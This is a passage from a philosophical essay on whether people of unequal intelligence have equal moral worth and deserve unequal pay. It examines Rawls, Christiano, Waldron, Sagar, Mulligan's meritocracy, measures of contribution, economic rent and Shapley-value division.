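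The comparison is helpful partly because it shows what Rawls still has to justify. Being in California matters because a legislature has made one set of laws for everyone inside the border. No one has set such a border for persons, so Rawls needs a reason for putting it in one place and for ignoring differences among those inside it. Arneson objects that Rawls gives no reason and does not even say where the minimum lies. Making the border a wide grey zone would remove the worry that a tiny difference decides everything, but it would not explain why differences among people well above it should be ignored. Kirby (2024) argues more generally that whatever range an egalitarian picks, a sceptic can propose one slightly higher or lower and ask why that would be wrong.

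Christiano finds attractive, but argues against, the view that differences above the line are too small to matter because the gap between Einstein and the rest of us is slight next to the gap between any adult and a dog. Christiano answers that people have traditionally placed God and the angels above human beings because of their greater reason. So we can make sense of higher standing above the line, whether or not angels exist.

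Christiano instead looks for a real break in nature that would explain the line. Other mammals have some elements of morality and can plan ahead, but as far as we can tell they do not question whether their impulses and norms are good. Human beings do, and they have rewritten their moral codes and laws as a result. This seems to me a much better place to draw the line than an unexplained minimum. Kirby objects that it only moves the difficulty, because some people are better than others at reflecting on their values, just as some objects are longer than others even though all are equal in having a length.

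Everyday rights suggest that the second premise is weaker than it looks. An adult who understands what an operation involves may refuse it, and a surgeon, who understands operations far better, has no stronger right to refuse one on herself. The right protects a person's say over her own body, and once she understands enough to have that say, knowing more does not strengthen her right. A sceptic will answer that the law draws such lines for convenience and that these rights do not measure anyone's worth. That may be so, but for at least some capacities, having more than enough gives a person no stronger rights, and the sceptic has not shown that the basis of moral worth is different.

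Christiano similarly argues that a being that can run its own life by reason is not there merely for other people's use, and that we can see this about each person without comparing them with anyone else. Even if Ada has more of this capacity than Ben, this is no truer of her than of him. Mcbride (2017) and Cupit go further. Mcbride argues in a thesis that human worth is neither equal nor unequal, although everyone matters and nobody matters more than anyone else. Cupit finds it more promising to base equal treatment on the fact that people are individuals than on any equality between them.

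Comparisons are hard to exclude, though. Christiano admits that if a lifeboat can't hold everyone, differences in rational capacity might affect how strong the reasons are against throwing a particular person off. He doesn't settle between two positions. The first is that people have equal standing in one respect and unequal standing in another. The second, which he leans towards, is that we should treat differences in reason above the line like other differences in natural talent, which don't raise anyone's rank and may even call for some redistribution to those who have less. The second position is better for Ben, because his lower ability wouldn't lower his rank and might give him a claim on others.

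### Carter: declining to grade people

The political philosopher Ian Carter proposed in 2011 that respect for persons includes treating them as opaque. We may check that someone has the minimum capacities of a responsible agent, but we should not measure how much of those capacities she has beyond that minimum. Carter calls this opacity respect. Kirby reads him as linking it to praise, blame and resentment, which make sense only towards someone we regard as the author of her actions. If we look too closely at what lies behind those actions, we seem to find only a collection of causes and no author.

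Carter's proposal is partly right. Suppose that a government gave citizens extra votes for high IQ scores. Ben would have a complaint even if the tests were accurate, partly because his fitness to vote is none of the government's business. But Christiano raises two objections to the proposal. First, we have to look inside people to see whether they reach the minimum, so it is arbitrary to forbid a second look to see whether some have reached a higher level. Second, even if the second look is wrong, it follows only that we must treat people *as if* they were equal, not that they are equal.

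Kirby adds an example from criminal law, the common-law defence of provocation, which reduces murder to manslaughter if the killer suddenly lost control of himself. A court that accepts the defence has examined the killer's mind and judged his self-control deficient, yet it still convicts him and holds him responsible. So a court can grade someone's agency without denying that he has it. The philosopher Christopher Bennett has replied that courts are only asking what the accused can properly answer for, which is a way of respecting him. Kirby agrees that this is respectful, but thinks the court does it by examining his mind.

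Arneson considers a view that is related to Carter's but more practical. It holds that we should treat everyone equally as a rule of thumb, because we are bad at measuring moral and rational capacity and prejudice distorts our judgment of it. He doubts this is all people mean by equality. He thinks his own right to live as he likes, provided he harms nobody, should count for as much as anyone else's, although he takes it to be beyond dispute that many people are cleverer than he is. This belief does not depend on uncertainty about people's abilities.

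### Waldron: many capacities and one human story

*One Another's Equals* (2017), by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, is the fullest recent attempt to defend Rawls's idea. Waldron thinks human equality must rest on several capacities rather than one, including reason, love, the power to run one's own life and the ability to think and act morally. He thinks of people as falling within a range on each. He argues that we have to consider these ranges together and also notice the more obvious ways in which people are unequal, moving back and forth between them, which he calls scintillation.

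Adding capacities helps against anyone who would rank people by intelligence, since Ben may love his children more wisely than Ada loves hers. But it does not explain why any of the ranges should matter more than the differences within them, and Sagar complains in his review of the book that Waldron does not address that question. Waldron's deeper support for equality is religious. He is an Anglican and suggests that one story of creation, sin and redemption can be told about every human being. Sagar points out that this will not persuade people who do not believe in God.

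Pojman and Waldron are at least consistent, and for a believer the religious answer has advantages. If God gives people their worth, no human capacity has to do so, and differences in capacity need not matter. But belief in a divine order does not guarantee equality. Kirby's 2017 paper mentions the *Mahabharata*, the ancient Indian epic, where theology supports inequality because people are born unequal in purity as a result of how they lived in past lives. The religious argument for equality depends on the more specific belief that God values human souls equally.

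Waldron (2024), in *Basic and Relational Equality*, also replies to philosophers who see equality mainly as a relation between people, in a society without masters and inferiors. He argues that such ideals still depend on equal human standing. If he is right, nobody can avoid the sceptic's challenge just by describing how a society should be organised.

### Equal shares of a different total

Kirby himself suggests accepting that people's capacities differ and looking for an equality in how they use them, an idea he takes from a 1944 paper by Herbert Spiegelberg. Similarly, boxes that hold anything from one cubic metre to a hundred have very different volumes, but each can be anywhere from empty to full.

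Suppose the most good Ada could do in her life is 60, and the most Ben could do is 30. If Ada does 45 and Ben does 24, Ada has done far more good, but she has done 75 percent of what she could and Ben has done 80 percent. Spiegelberg thought the moral value of a person's efforts depends on this percentage, and in that respect Ada and Ben have the same opportunity, because either could reach 100 percent. Kirby suggests it is unfair if equally good people can make very unequal differences to the world. He compares a national leader with someone just as generous and brave whose lesser abilities keep her in her village, and thinks a society might have reason to give the villager more chances to make a difference.

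I find this more promising as an account of what we admire in people than as a basis for their standing. Cupit asks why our standing should depend on what we could do but never will. Another difficulty is that the equality comes from dividing each person's achievement by their own maximum, which works for anything with a maximum above zero. If a dog can do a little good by comforting a lonely man, the dog could reach 100 percent too. To exclude the dog, we would need to say what kind of good counts, which would raise the question of people who can barely do that kind of good. Kirby presents the idea as a line of research, not a finished answer.

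### Equality as a commitment

Perhaps equal worth is something we adopt rather than discover. Arthur Danto, an American philosopher, told a story about a committee at his university that had to write disciplinary rules after the student revolt of 1968 and worried about what right it had to do so. A man from the law school explained that you have a right if you say you have it and nobody denies it. Pojman, who retells the story, thinks that more respectable philosophers end up close to this view. Kai Nielsen treated equal worth as a moral commitment that he could not prove to someone who rejected it. Feinberg thought that ascribing human worth to people expresses an attitude of respect, and does not name a property they have, as calling them strong would. He thought this attitude rests on nothing deeper, though he added that a world with equal rights is more just and less dangerous.

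Pojman objects that a bare commitment to equality is hard to keep up when people's abilities are so visibly unequal. This is not quite fair, since a commitment to equality is not a claim about abilities, but it is fair to ask why we should commit ourselves to equality and not to something else. Andrea Sangiovanni's *Humanity Without Dignity* (2017) starts from the wrongness of treating people as inferiors. On this account, human beings need a stable sense of who they are, and we attack it when we dehumanise or stigmatise them, treat them as children or use them as objects. Sagar, in the same review, liked the approach but pointed out that people also differ in how vulnerable they are to such cruelty, so it is unclear why they are protected equally. He thought the approach lacked a history of how people came to believe in equality.

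He supplied one in his book *Basic Equality* (2024), which Gilabert (2024) summarises in a review of the same title. People tend to sort the world into kinds and to believe that each kind has a hidden essence. This habit has helped people treat other races and peoples as less than human, but it also lets us think that all human beings share an essence. Sagar argues that in the West this idea owed much to the Christian teaching that God made everyone in his image, and that it became dominant in a secular form after the Second World War, when liberal democracies wanted to set themselves apart from fascism and communism. There is no human essence, but we act as if there were one and as if it alone decided a person's basic worth. Sagar thinks we have good reason to carry on, because societies that live by this fiction are less cruel and less unjust.

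Sagar wants to reassure people who already believe in equality that they can go on believing in it after learning where the belief came from. He does not expect to convince a bigot who is untroubled by cruelty. Gilabert admires Sagar's history of the belief but not his justification for it. Sagar writes that if we all stopped seeing and treating one another as equals, we would stop *being* equals. Gilabert thinks this gets disagreement wrong, because someone who says that people are equal thinks that those who deny it are mistaken, however sincerely they hold their values. An abolitionist in a slave society did not mean that slaves would become their owners' equals once enough people agreed. Sagar can say that we condemn such societies by our own values, but the abolitionist surely wanted to say more.

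### People with severe cognitive disabilities

The hardest cases for every account so far are human beings who may never be able to reason about right and wrong, make plans or use language. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. Most babies soon become more rational than the horse, but a few people never do. Hardly anyone thinks that a woman with a profound intellectual disability matters less than a clever ape, but the accounts differ in whether they can explain why she doesn't.

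| Account | What gives equal standing | People with severe cognitive disabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Vlastos | Being human, whatever one's merits | Included |
| Williams | Human feelings, needs and projects | Mostly included, since they can feel pain and affection |
| Singer | Having interests | Their interests count, but no more than an animal's similar ones |
| Rawls | A minimum sense of justice and conception of a good life | Left as an unsolved difficulty |
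| Carter | A minimum capacity for agency | Not covered below the minimum |
| Christiano | Being able to reflect on one's values | A different standing, though love and family ties affect how we should treat them |
| Waldron | Several human capacities, and God's relation to every person | Included, with the help of the religious story |
| Sagar | A shared practice of treating all human beings as equals | Included for as long as the practice lasts |

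The accounts that include everyone appeal to humanity, God or a practice, and none of these satisfies the sceptic. The accounts that explain why persons have worth tend to leave some human beings out. As far as I can tell, no account in the table avoids both problems.

Robert Nozick thought that philosophers had dismissed the moral importance of species too quickly. In 1983 he wrote that even a person no more rational than some other mammal is a human being and that we must treat him as one, and that hardly anyone had tried to build a theory of why species matters. He suggested that members of a species may favour their own kind, as people favour their families. Arneson replies that this would give us permission to favour disabled human beings but no duty to do so. To get a duty, we would have to say that a Martian is wrong to prefer saving ten ordinary humans to saving one demented Martian,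 which seems a strange moral rule. Nozick also suggested that the difference between humans and other animals might lie in a pattern too complex to state briefly. Arneson answers that a persecutor of Jews could make the same claim about the difference between Jews and other people.

The American philosopher Jeff McMahan argued that how unfortunate someone is depends on the gap between the life she has and the best life her own native capacities made possible. We don't pity a rhinoceros for being unable to enjoy opera, because it never had the capacity to. On this view, if Bertrand Russell had suffered brain damage at the height of his powers, he would have been far more unfortunate than a person born with the same limited abilities. Justice might therefore not require us to spend as much as possible on people born with severe impairments.

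Arneson's counterexample compares three adults. The first is poor and was born with little intelligence or charm. The second is also poor, but bright and charming. The third is rich and was once brilliant, but an accident has left her with ordinary intelligence. Her prospects are as good as the second person's and much better than the first's. Yet she has fallen furthest from her potential, so on McMahan's account she is the most unfortunate of the three, and the other two might have to pay to help her. This would in effect give people a right to better lives in proportion to the talents they were born with. Arneson thinks that if a person who has always been impaired would enjoy a holiday in Bermuda, her poor prospects are a reason to help her before someone better off. He hesitates only over human beings so impaired that they may not count as persons.

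Our confidence about such people is itself evidence. If the first premise implies that they matter less than an ape does, many of us are more certain that the implication is false than that the premise is true. Someone who reasons this way is entitled to doubt the sceptic's theory of worth without having a rival one. Christiano's remark about love and family ties seems to me to fall short of what we believe, because we would not think that an orphan whom nobody loved mattered any less.

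### From a test score to a person's worth

Ben is not one of these borderline cases. People with scores like his hold jobs, raise children, keep promises and argue about politics, so they are well inside any range that Rawls or Waldron could have had in mind. Any inference from Ben's IQ score to lower worth therefore has to rely on the argument about degrees, which concerns the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. An intelligence test measures at most part of this ability. Questions about word meanings and number series require reasoning, but they don't test whether someone would act on a good reason, for example by returning a lost wallet.

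Aristotle thought the kind of reason that matters is mainly the kind used in understanding the world, while Kant thought it is the kind used in deciding what to do. A high intelligence test score is better evidence of the first kind. Arneson adds that the capacities relevant to moral standing have many dimensions, so a person may do well on one and badly on another, and that these capacities are hard to measure from behaviour.

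Moral worth may not depend on reason alone. Science fiction has many highly intelligent creatures that want only to hunt and kill, and nobody thinks their intelligence gives them higher worth. Arneson wonders whether we value human beings partly for sympathy, friendliness and love. He does not think this defeats the sceptic, since people differ in these traits too. He would rank below Einstein in intelligence and below Mother Teresa in kindness. But if these traits count, we can't rank people's worth by intelligence alone. A sceptic who counted both would have to say how much kindness is equal in worth to a given amount of intelligence, and nobody has proposed a way to do that.

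Suppose, for illustration, that there were an agreed measure of the capacity to recognise and act on moral reasons, and that it correlated 0.2 with IQ scores, as income does. By the same calculation as for job performance, a real person with Ben's score would have more of this capacity than a real person with Ada's about one time in three. Even someone who accepted all three of the sceptic's premises would therefore need to find such a measure, and show that its correlation with IQ scores is much higher than 0.2, before concluding much about anyone's worth from an IQ test.

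## The meritocratic view: people deserve the rewards of talent they put to use

Meritocrats think that two people can matter equally and still deserve unequal pay, because pay should depend on what people do with their abilities. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which calls a just division a kind of proportion and defines proportion as "equality of ratios". On this view, two people may rightly get unequal shares if each person's share is in the same ratio to their merit.

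The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on meritocracy gives an example in which three people share 100 units of some good in proportion to their merit. Two have equal merit and the third has twice as much as either, so the two get 25 units each and the third gets 50. On this view, equal shares would be just only if all three had equal merit.

This arithmetic requires a measure with a true zero. Money has one, and Aristotle compared dividing common goods to a business partnership, whose members draw on the common funds in proportion to what they paid in. An IQ score has no true zero, so nobody could calculate fair shares from Ada's 130 and Ben's 85. Merit has to mean something else, and people disagree about what. In *Book 5* of the same work, Aristotle says everyone wants distribution by merit, but democrats identify merit with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth,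 and aristocrats with excellence.

### Equal opportunity and reward by merit

Modern meritocrats want equal opportunity as well as reward by merit. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), the Georgetown philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that justice is entirely a matter of giving people what they deserve. He thinks a society does this by giving every child roughly equal schooling and health care, and then distributing jobs and income strictly on merit. David Miller gives desert a smaller role. He thinks it should govern people's dealings when they work together for economic ends, while need and equality should govern other parts of life.

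Brouwer (2025), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Meritocracy*, describes this as a "starting-gate" view, in which the state does a lot to equalise the chances of children and young adults and much less for people after that.

Mulligan thinks that neither part works without the other. In *Meritocracy Rules*, an interview with 3:16, he calls the fastest runner in a race who also had a head start "meritorious, but not deserving". His argument relies on the rule that the basis for a person's desert must be a fact about that person. Suppose that Daisy and Myrtle both apply to Yale, and Daisy is the better applicant only because her rich parents sent her to an elite school. Her merits are real, but they are partly the result of her parents' success or inheritance, so rewarding them partly rewards what other people did. On The Inequality Podcast, Mulligan made the same point about an heir who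 invests 10 million dollars and receives half a million a year, because the heir contributes nothing to the economy beyond what the money does. Mulligan would confiscate nearly all inheritances.

No state can make opportunities perfectly equal, if only because some parents give their children more attention than others. Mulligan answers that desert comes in degrees. Daisy has a weaker claim to her place than she would have had if opportunities had been equal, and an applicant who won a place despite a poor start would certainly deserve it. This seems right, but if the money Daisy's parents spent on her weakens her claim, the genes they gave her might weaken it too. Mulligan counts natural talent as part of the person and family money as external, a distinction his critics dispute.

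### Hiring by merit

Meritocrats hold that the best-qualified applicant deserves the job, even if someone else would bring the firm more profit. Some orchestras come close to this ideal by having players audition behind a screen, so the jury can judge only the music.

Miller bases his case for hiring by merit on the pay people deserve. People mostly earn through their jobs, so an employer who gives a post to his nephew stops a better candidate from contributing what she could and from earning what she would have deserved for it.

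The American philosopher George Sher gave a different reason in his book *Desert* (1987). An employer who hires by merit considers only how well the applicants would do the work. Sher called this "a way of taking seriously the potential agency" of those who succeed and those who fail. Someone who wants to be a nurse spends years becoming good at nursing, and an employer who rejects her for her accent makes those years count for nothing. Mulligan adds that people change who they are when they train for a job, so an employer who disregards their merits takes away some of their control over their own lives.

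This is a good reason to judge applicants by what they can do, but it is less clearly a reason to say that the best one deserves the job. Ada and Ben are equally diligent, so if both apply for the demanding post, Ada has done no more than Ben to make herself fit for it. She is better because of a talent she was born with. Sher's argument gives both of them a right to a fair hearing, but the claim that Ada deserves the job more than Ben must rest on the difference in their talent.

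Mulligan also argues that people who attack hiring by merit often rely on it. In 2003, firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took a promotion exam. No Black firefighter qualified on the results, and the city refused to certify them. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. They thought they had earned promotion. Firefighters on the other side called the questions outdated or irrelevant to their work, which is also an argument about merit. Mulligan imagines a mayor who wants some Black officers whatever the results, because the city needs them in its leadership. He thinks the mayor may have practical reasons for this, but not reasons of justice. Someone who thinks justice includes more than desert would disagree, and the New Haven case gives them no reason to change their mind.

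### Why contribution and not effort

The difficulty with income is to say what merit is. Mulligan considers three answers that philosophers have given.

Some philosophers think that people deserve income to compensate for the burdens of their work, such as long training or unpleasant conditions. Mulligan objects with the example of a racist who takes a job alongside Black colleagues and suffers because of it. The racist's burden is real, but nobody thinks he deserves extra pay for it.

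Others think that people deserve income for effort. Mulligan objects with the example of a community garden where one member works harder than everyone else, weeding a plot in which nobody has planted anything. He does not deserve more vegetables. Paying for effort would also penalise people who have learned to work more easily. A joiner with ten years' practice can hang a door with half the effort of a beginner, and it would be odd to pay her half as much for it.

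That leaves contribution, which Miller understands as what people add to others' welfare by providing goods and services those others want. If Anne contributes twice as much to the garden as Beth, she deserves twice as much of the harvest. The idea is not only a conservative one, since Karl Marx accepted it for the socialist stage he expected before full communism.

Mulligan thinks contribution alone is not enough to make someone deserve income, because luck can produce it. He compares two chief executives. One is brilliant and tireless, but her company fails because of events nobody could have foreseen. The other is stupid and careless, but her company thrives by chance. Mulligan thinks the first deserves the higher salary, and concludes that people deserve income for contributions that come from their merit. For the same reason, two people of equal merit who set up lemonade stands on different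 streets would deserve the same income if only luck made one street busier.

### Measuring a contribution

Suppose Ada and Ben each sell ten items a day, and neither uses materials or machines supplied by anyone else. Ada's items sell for 6 each, though her customers would pay up to 10. Ben's sell for 3 each, though his customers would pay up to 9. These figures are invented, but they fit the 60 and 30 that the two produce.

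One measure of a seller's contribution is willingness to pay, the most that customers would have paid. Another is consumer surplus, the difference between that amount and the price. A customer who pays the most she was willing to pay is no better off for buying, so on this measure the seller has contributed nothing to her. Standard economic theory uses marginal product, the amount by which total output rises when one more person takes part and everything else stays the same. Here, marginal product is the value of what each seller sells.

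| Measure | Ada's contribution | Ben's contribution | Ada's and Ben's shares of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | 100 | 90 | 47 and 43 |
| Consumer surplus | 40 | 60 | 36 and 54 |
| Marginal product | 60 | 30 | 60 and 30 |

The choice of measure can therefore reverse the ranking. In an example from the encyclopedia's article, people will pay a lot for a diamond ring and little for a jug of water, although the person who supplies the water plausibly contributes more.

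Defenders of markets usually measure contribution by marginal product, because in simple models of a competitive economy every worker's pay equals it. The American economist John Bates Clark argued in 1899 that this makes ideal markets just, and Mulligan thinks he was basically correct about ideal markets. However, marginal products don't always add up to the total. Suppose one gardener alone grows 50 kilos of beans, and two equally good gardeners grow 80 on the same land. Taking either away would lose 30 kilos, so their marginal products add up to 60, which is 20 kilos less than they grew. Mulligan would divide the whole total in proportion to marginal product, the same arithmetic Aristotle used, so each gardener would get 40 kilos.

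All three measures depend on the assumption that a thing is valuable because people want it. Someone who thinks a cigarette maker contributes nothing, however well the cigarettes sell, needs an account of value that does not depend on what people will pay.

### Economic rent

Actual markets often pay people for something other than contribution. Economists use the term economic rent for income beyond what it takes to bring something into use. The original example was land. A man who controls a wild orchard can charge people to pick the fruit, but the trees would bear just as much if nobody paid him. A joiner, by contrast, will not hang doors unless he is paid.

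Mulligan (2018), in *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?*, examined six kinds of economic rent and concluded that people deserve none of them and that confiscating them would not be unjust. His book gives several examples. One study of American chief executives found that their pay rose by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in accounting returns, whether the rise came from skill or luck. The toy company Mattel paid its chief executive, Jill Barad, 7.5 million dollars when it dismissed her. Another study found that handsome men earned 5 percent more for the same work and ugly men 9 percent less. Firms also make money by lobbying for favourable rules, which takes hard work and skill but produces nothing that anyone else wants.

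The pay of stars is a harder case. Mulligan points out that major-league baseball players earned about $5 million a year on average, while many players one level below earned less than a poverty wage, though the major leaguers were not a hundred times better. The same happens with singers, because fans have no close substitute for their favourite and another recording costs almost nothing to make. Mulligan admits that a star's income reflects how much she pleases her fans, but he thinks much of it is undeserved because it depends on a fact about other people, that none of them is a close competitor.

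The review of *Justice and the Meritocratic State* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that Mulligan's theory of merit does not settle enough. Nearly everyone agrees that people should get their due, but they disagree about how much a chief executive or a music star is due. Brouwer reports that some philosophers also doubt that merit alone can fix a scale of pay. The objection is strong because Mulligan has no way to work out what a star should be paid if her merit is only slightly greater than her rival's but her contribution is a thousand times greater.

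Part of Ada's pay may also be rent, depending on the definition. She would do the demanding job for 50, as she does under the modest premium, so at least 10 of the 60 she gets under pay by contribution is more than it takes to get her to do the job. By the economists' usual definition, that 10 is rent. Mulligan also describes rent as pay beyond a person's meritorious contribution, and by that definition none of Ada's 60 is rent. The choice of definition makes no difference to the orchard case. A meritocrat who wants Ada to keep the whole 60 has to use the second definition, but the common argument that governments can tax rent without making anyone work less depends on the first.

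### How unequal a meritocracy would be

Mulligan expects his ideal society to be more equal than any present one, including the Scandinavian countries. Nobody would inherit a fortune. Equal schooling and health care would narrow the differences in people's skills, and the state would tax away rents, which go mostly to the people at the top. In the United States, according to his book, the top 1 percent received 20 percent of national income and the bottom half 13 percent. He cites the economist Dean Baker's estimate that four kinds of rent alone came to between 6.2 and 8.5 percent of American economic output.

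Mulligan also thinks that talent itself explains little of income inequality. Strenze found that IQ scores correlate only about 0.2 with income, and a study of Sweden attributed 76 percent of income inequality to effort, 13 percent to IQ and 8 percent to parents' income. But the study counted as effort whatever its other measures left unexplained. Mulligan admits that this remainder might include some natural traits, and it might also include a good deal of luck.

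He is probably right about the direction, since abolishing inheritance and taxing rents would both take money mainly from the rich. The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on how much of the highest pay is rent, which economists can't observe directly. A society that paid strictly by marginal product could still be very unequal if a few people's work were worth enormous sums to others.

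### Paying Ada more without ranking her higher

Ada and Ben have had equal opportunities, since they differ only in natural talent. If marginal product is the right measure, the meritocratic division of the 90 they produce is 60 for Ada and 30 for Ben. Ada deserves the extra 30 for her work, not for her IQ. If she took the easy job, she would deserve 30, the same as Ben, even though her IQ would still be 130. Mulligan makes the same point with Wilbur, a children's doctor by day and a brilliant banjo player at home. Wilbur's playing gives him no claim to income until he tries to earn money from it.

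Mulligan argues that valuing talent does not commit us to valuing talented people more. He calls that inference a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must have the qualities of its parts. A rock band made up of brilliant musicians, for example, can be a bad band. He adds that someone who makes the most of modest abilities deserves more esteem than a gifted person who neglects hers.

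Pointing out the fallacy shows only that greater talent does not prove greater worth. It leaves open whether people are equal in worth. Mulligan doubts that they are. He quotes with approval John Stuart Mill's remark that "one person is not as good as another", though he also says that we owe people a respect that doesn't depend on their natural capacities. Other meritocrats need not share his doubt, because paying people in proportion to their contributions requires ranking only the contributions. A clothing factory owner who pays by the shirt will pay a fast machinist more than a slow one, but may still believe that both lives matter equally.

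### Who decides what counts as talent

In *Earning rent with your talent*, the sociologist Jonathan Mijs (2020) argues that even the ranking of contributions is less neutral than it looks. He compares talent today to inherited land in feudal societies, as a source of money and status that nobody challenges. In his account, parents pass talent on through genes and upbringing, powerful institutions decide what counts as talent, and people in protected positions turn it into money.

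Mijs's best-documented example comes from the sociologist Jerome Karabel's research in the archives of Harvard, Princeton and Yale. After the First World War, these universities wanted fewer Catholic and Jewish students. They added "character" to their standards, then letters of recommendation and interviews, and finally athletic ability, all of which made it easier to reject able applicants they did not want. Mijs also points to lawyers, who limit their own numbers through bar examinations and have persuaded many governments to require a notary for the sale of a house.

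A meritocrat can accept both examples. The universities used a false definition of merit, and the complaint is that they turned away better students. If examinations exist to keep lawyers scarce, lawyers' extra income is economic rent, which Mulligan wants to remove. Mijs cites Mulligan on the pay of stars.

Basketball is a harder case for them. The game dates from 1891, and the National Basketball Association from 1946. Before the game existed, the ability to throw a ball through a hoop was worth nothing to anyone. Today it can earn a player 45 million dollars in a season, and nobody cheated to bring this about. The player's contribution, and so what he deserves, depends on whether he was born into a society that likes the game.

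A reward can depend on what other people want and still seem deserved. We thank a lifeguard for rescuing a swimmer, even though she could do so only because the swimmer got into difficulty. But prices depend on supply as well as demand. Suppose that a thousand other people learn to do Ada's job, and the price of her day's work falls from 60 to 40. She works just as well as before, and her customers benefit just as much from what she makes, but her marginal product is now 40. According to *Wages, Talents, and Egalitarianism*, the economists Frank Knight, Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek all emphasised the role of luck in such prices, although they defended markets. The philosopher Joseph Heath goes further and argues that markets don't tend to reward talent as such.

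This is a serious problem for Mulligan in particular. He holds that stars don't deserve their rents because the rents depend on a lack of competitors, which is a fact about other people. Ada's 60 also depends on how few people can do what she does. The difference seems to be one of degree, and if so, his argument against the singer's millions also applies to some of Ada's extra 30.

### Contributions to joint work

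Ada and Ben work separately, so it is easy to say what each has produced. But most people work with others and with tools that somebody else owns. A worker who makes 100 widgets a day in a factory could make none without it, and the factory would produce nothing without workers. Some economists conclude that nobody can say how many of the 100 are due to the worker, and that marginal product therefore has no moral significance.

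Mulligan replies with a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Suppose an owner has tools that two equally good workers use. One worker with the tools produces 10, two produce 17, and nobody can produce anything without both tools and labour. If the owner left, the group would lose all 17, and if either worker left, it would lose 7. These marginal products add up to 31, but there is only 17 to share. Shapley's method is to imagine the three joining one at a time, in every possible order, and to average the rise in output that each person's arrival brings.

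| Order of joining | Owner adds | Worker 1 adds | Worker 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, worker 1, worker 2 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Owner, worker 2, worker 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Worker 1, owner, worker 2 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Worker 2, owner, worker 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Worker 1, worker 2, owner | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Worker 2, worker 1, owner | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The owner gets 9 and each worker gets 4, for a total of 17. Shapley proved that this is the only method that distributes the whole output, gives equal shares to people who contribute identically, gives nothing to anyone who adds nothing, and meets one further technical condition. Mulligan adds that the owner deserves the 9 only if she bought the tools with money she had earned, not if she inherited them.

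So a principled rule can divide a joint product, and the claim that contributions can't be separated is too strong. But the rule is hard to apply in a real firm, because it requires knowing what every possible group of employees would produce without the rest. Ten people can form more than a thousand such groups, and no firm has tried them all.

The result also depends on who else is available. If a second owner with identical tools joins the group and the extra tools add nothing to output, the same method reduces the first owner's share from 9 to about 3 and raises each worker's from 4 to about 5.4. The workers do exactly what they did before, so it seems much more natural to say that their bargaining position has improved than that they have become more deserving.

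Mulligan thinks it is more useful to identify income that clearly does not reflect contribution than to try to define contribution precisely. This lets him condemn an inherited fortune or a bonus for a chief executive who has failed, but not decide whether Ada deserves 60 or 50.

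## Rawls's view: unequal talent should work to everyone's benefit

Unlike Mulligan's method, John Rawls's theory settles what Ada should be paid. She should get 50, for reasons unrelated to what she deserves. In *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971 and later revised, Rawls (1999) looks for the rules on rights, jobs and income that people would accept if nobody could shape the rules to suit their own luck.

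Rawls proposes two principles. The first is that everyone should have the same basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech, freedom of conscience and personal property, and that no society may trade these away for economic gain. The second is that income and authority may be unequal only if the inequality benefits everyone and the better positions are open to all. Both conditions in the second principle are vague, and Rawls reads each in two ways, which gives four systems.

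| | Any efficient outcome will do | Inequalities must benefit the least advantaged |
|---|---|---|
| No law bars anyone from a job | Natural liberty | Natural aristocracy |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Liberal equality | Democratic equality |

### From natural liberty to democratic equality

An outcome is efficient if nobody could gain without someone else losing. This is a weak test. The modest premium and pay by contribution both pass it, and Rawls points out that even serfdom could pass if every reform left the landowners with less.

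In the system of natural liberty, the law bars nobody from any job, the market sets pay, and people accept whatever efficient outcome follows. That outcome depends on what people bring to the market, including property, schooling and talent. Suppose Clara is as gifted as Ada and as willing to work, but her parents were poor and took her out of school at fourteen. No law stops her applying for the demanding job, but she can't do it, so she earns 30 in the easy one. The class she was born into has halved what she can produce. Rawls thinks letting class affect income in this way is the most obvious injustice of natural liberty, because class of birth is "arbitrary from a moral point of view". He means that it is not a moral reason for anyone to have more or less than anyone else.

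Liberal equality deals with Clara's case by adding fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their class. This requires schools that even out class barriers and laws that stop wealth from concentrating in a few families. Mulligan's meritocracy is close to this system.

Rawls gives two reasons for not stopping there. The practical reason is that as long as children grow up in families, no state can give them equal chances, and even the willingness to make an effort depends partly on a happy home. The more important reason is that liberal equality would be defective even if it worked perfectly. Clara would earn as much as Ada, but Ben would still earn half as much as either of them because of what Rawls calls the natural lottery, the chance distribution of inborn abilities. Ben did no more to lose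 that lottery than Clara did to be born poor, so Rawls thinks that if Clara's case bothers us because it is arbitrary, Ben's should too.

Democratic equality therefore keeps fair equality of opportunity and adds the difference principle, under which inequalities in income and wealth are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

The remaining system, natural aristocracy, has the difference principle without fair opportunity. Gifted people from good families may prosper as long as the poor gain from it, but nobody makes a special effort to find and train people like Clara. In the lecture notes *Rawls on libertarianism*, Green (2009) argues that Rawls's own premises should lead him to settle on this system. If talent is as arbitrary as class, it is hard to see why a society should spend heavily on giving the talented poor the same chances as the talented rich,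 when it could spend the money on the worst off, talented or not. The two policies often coincide, because training Clara makes her more productive and some of the gain can go to Ben, but they differ when training her costs more than it brings in. Rawls answers that people shut out of good jobs lose the chance to develop themselves through skilled work as well as the pay. This concern is reasonable, but it does not follow from the arbitrariness of class, so the case for fair opportunity needs more than the argument Rawls gives at this point.

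### Whether talent is arbitrary in the way that class is

The step from Clara to Ben is the most disputed. The philosopher Alan Goldman agreed that nobody deserves to be born clever any more than they deserve to be born rich, but he objected that natural and social advantages differ in an important way. He argued that liberal theories like Rawls's also demand respect for people as distinct individuals, which is hard to combine with a demand to cancel out natural differences or use them for other people's benefit. An heir who lost her fortune would still be the same person, whereas Ada's quickness is part of who she is. Society also contributed to Clara's poor schooling and could have prevented it, but no institution gave Ben his genes.

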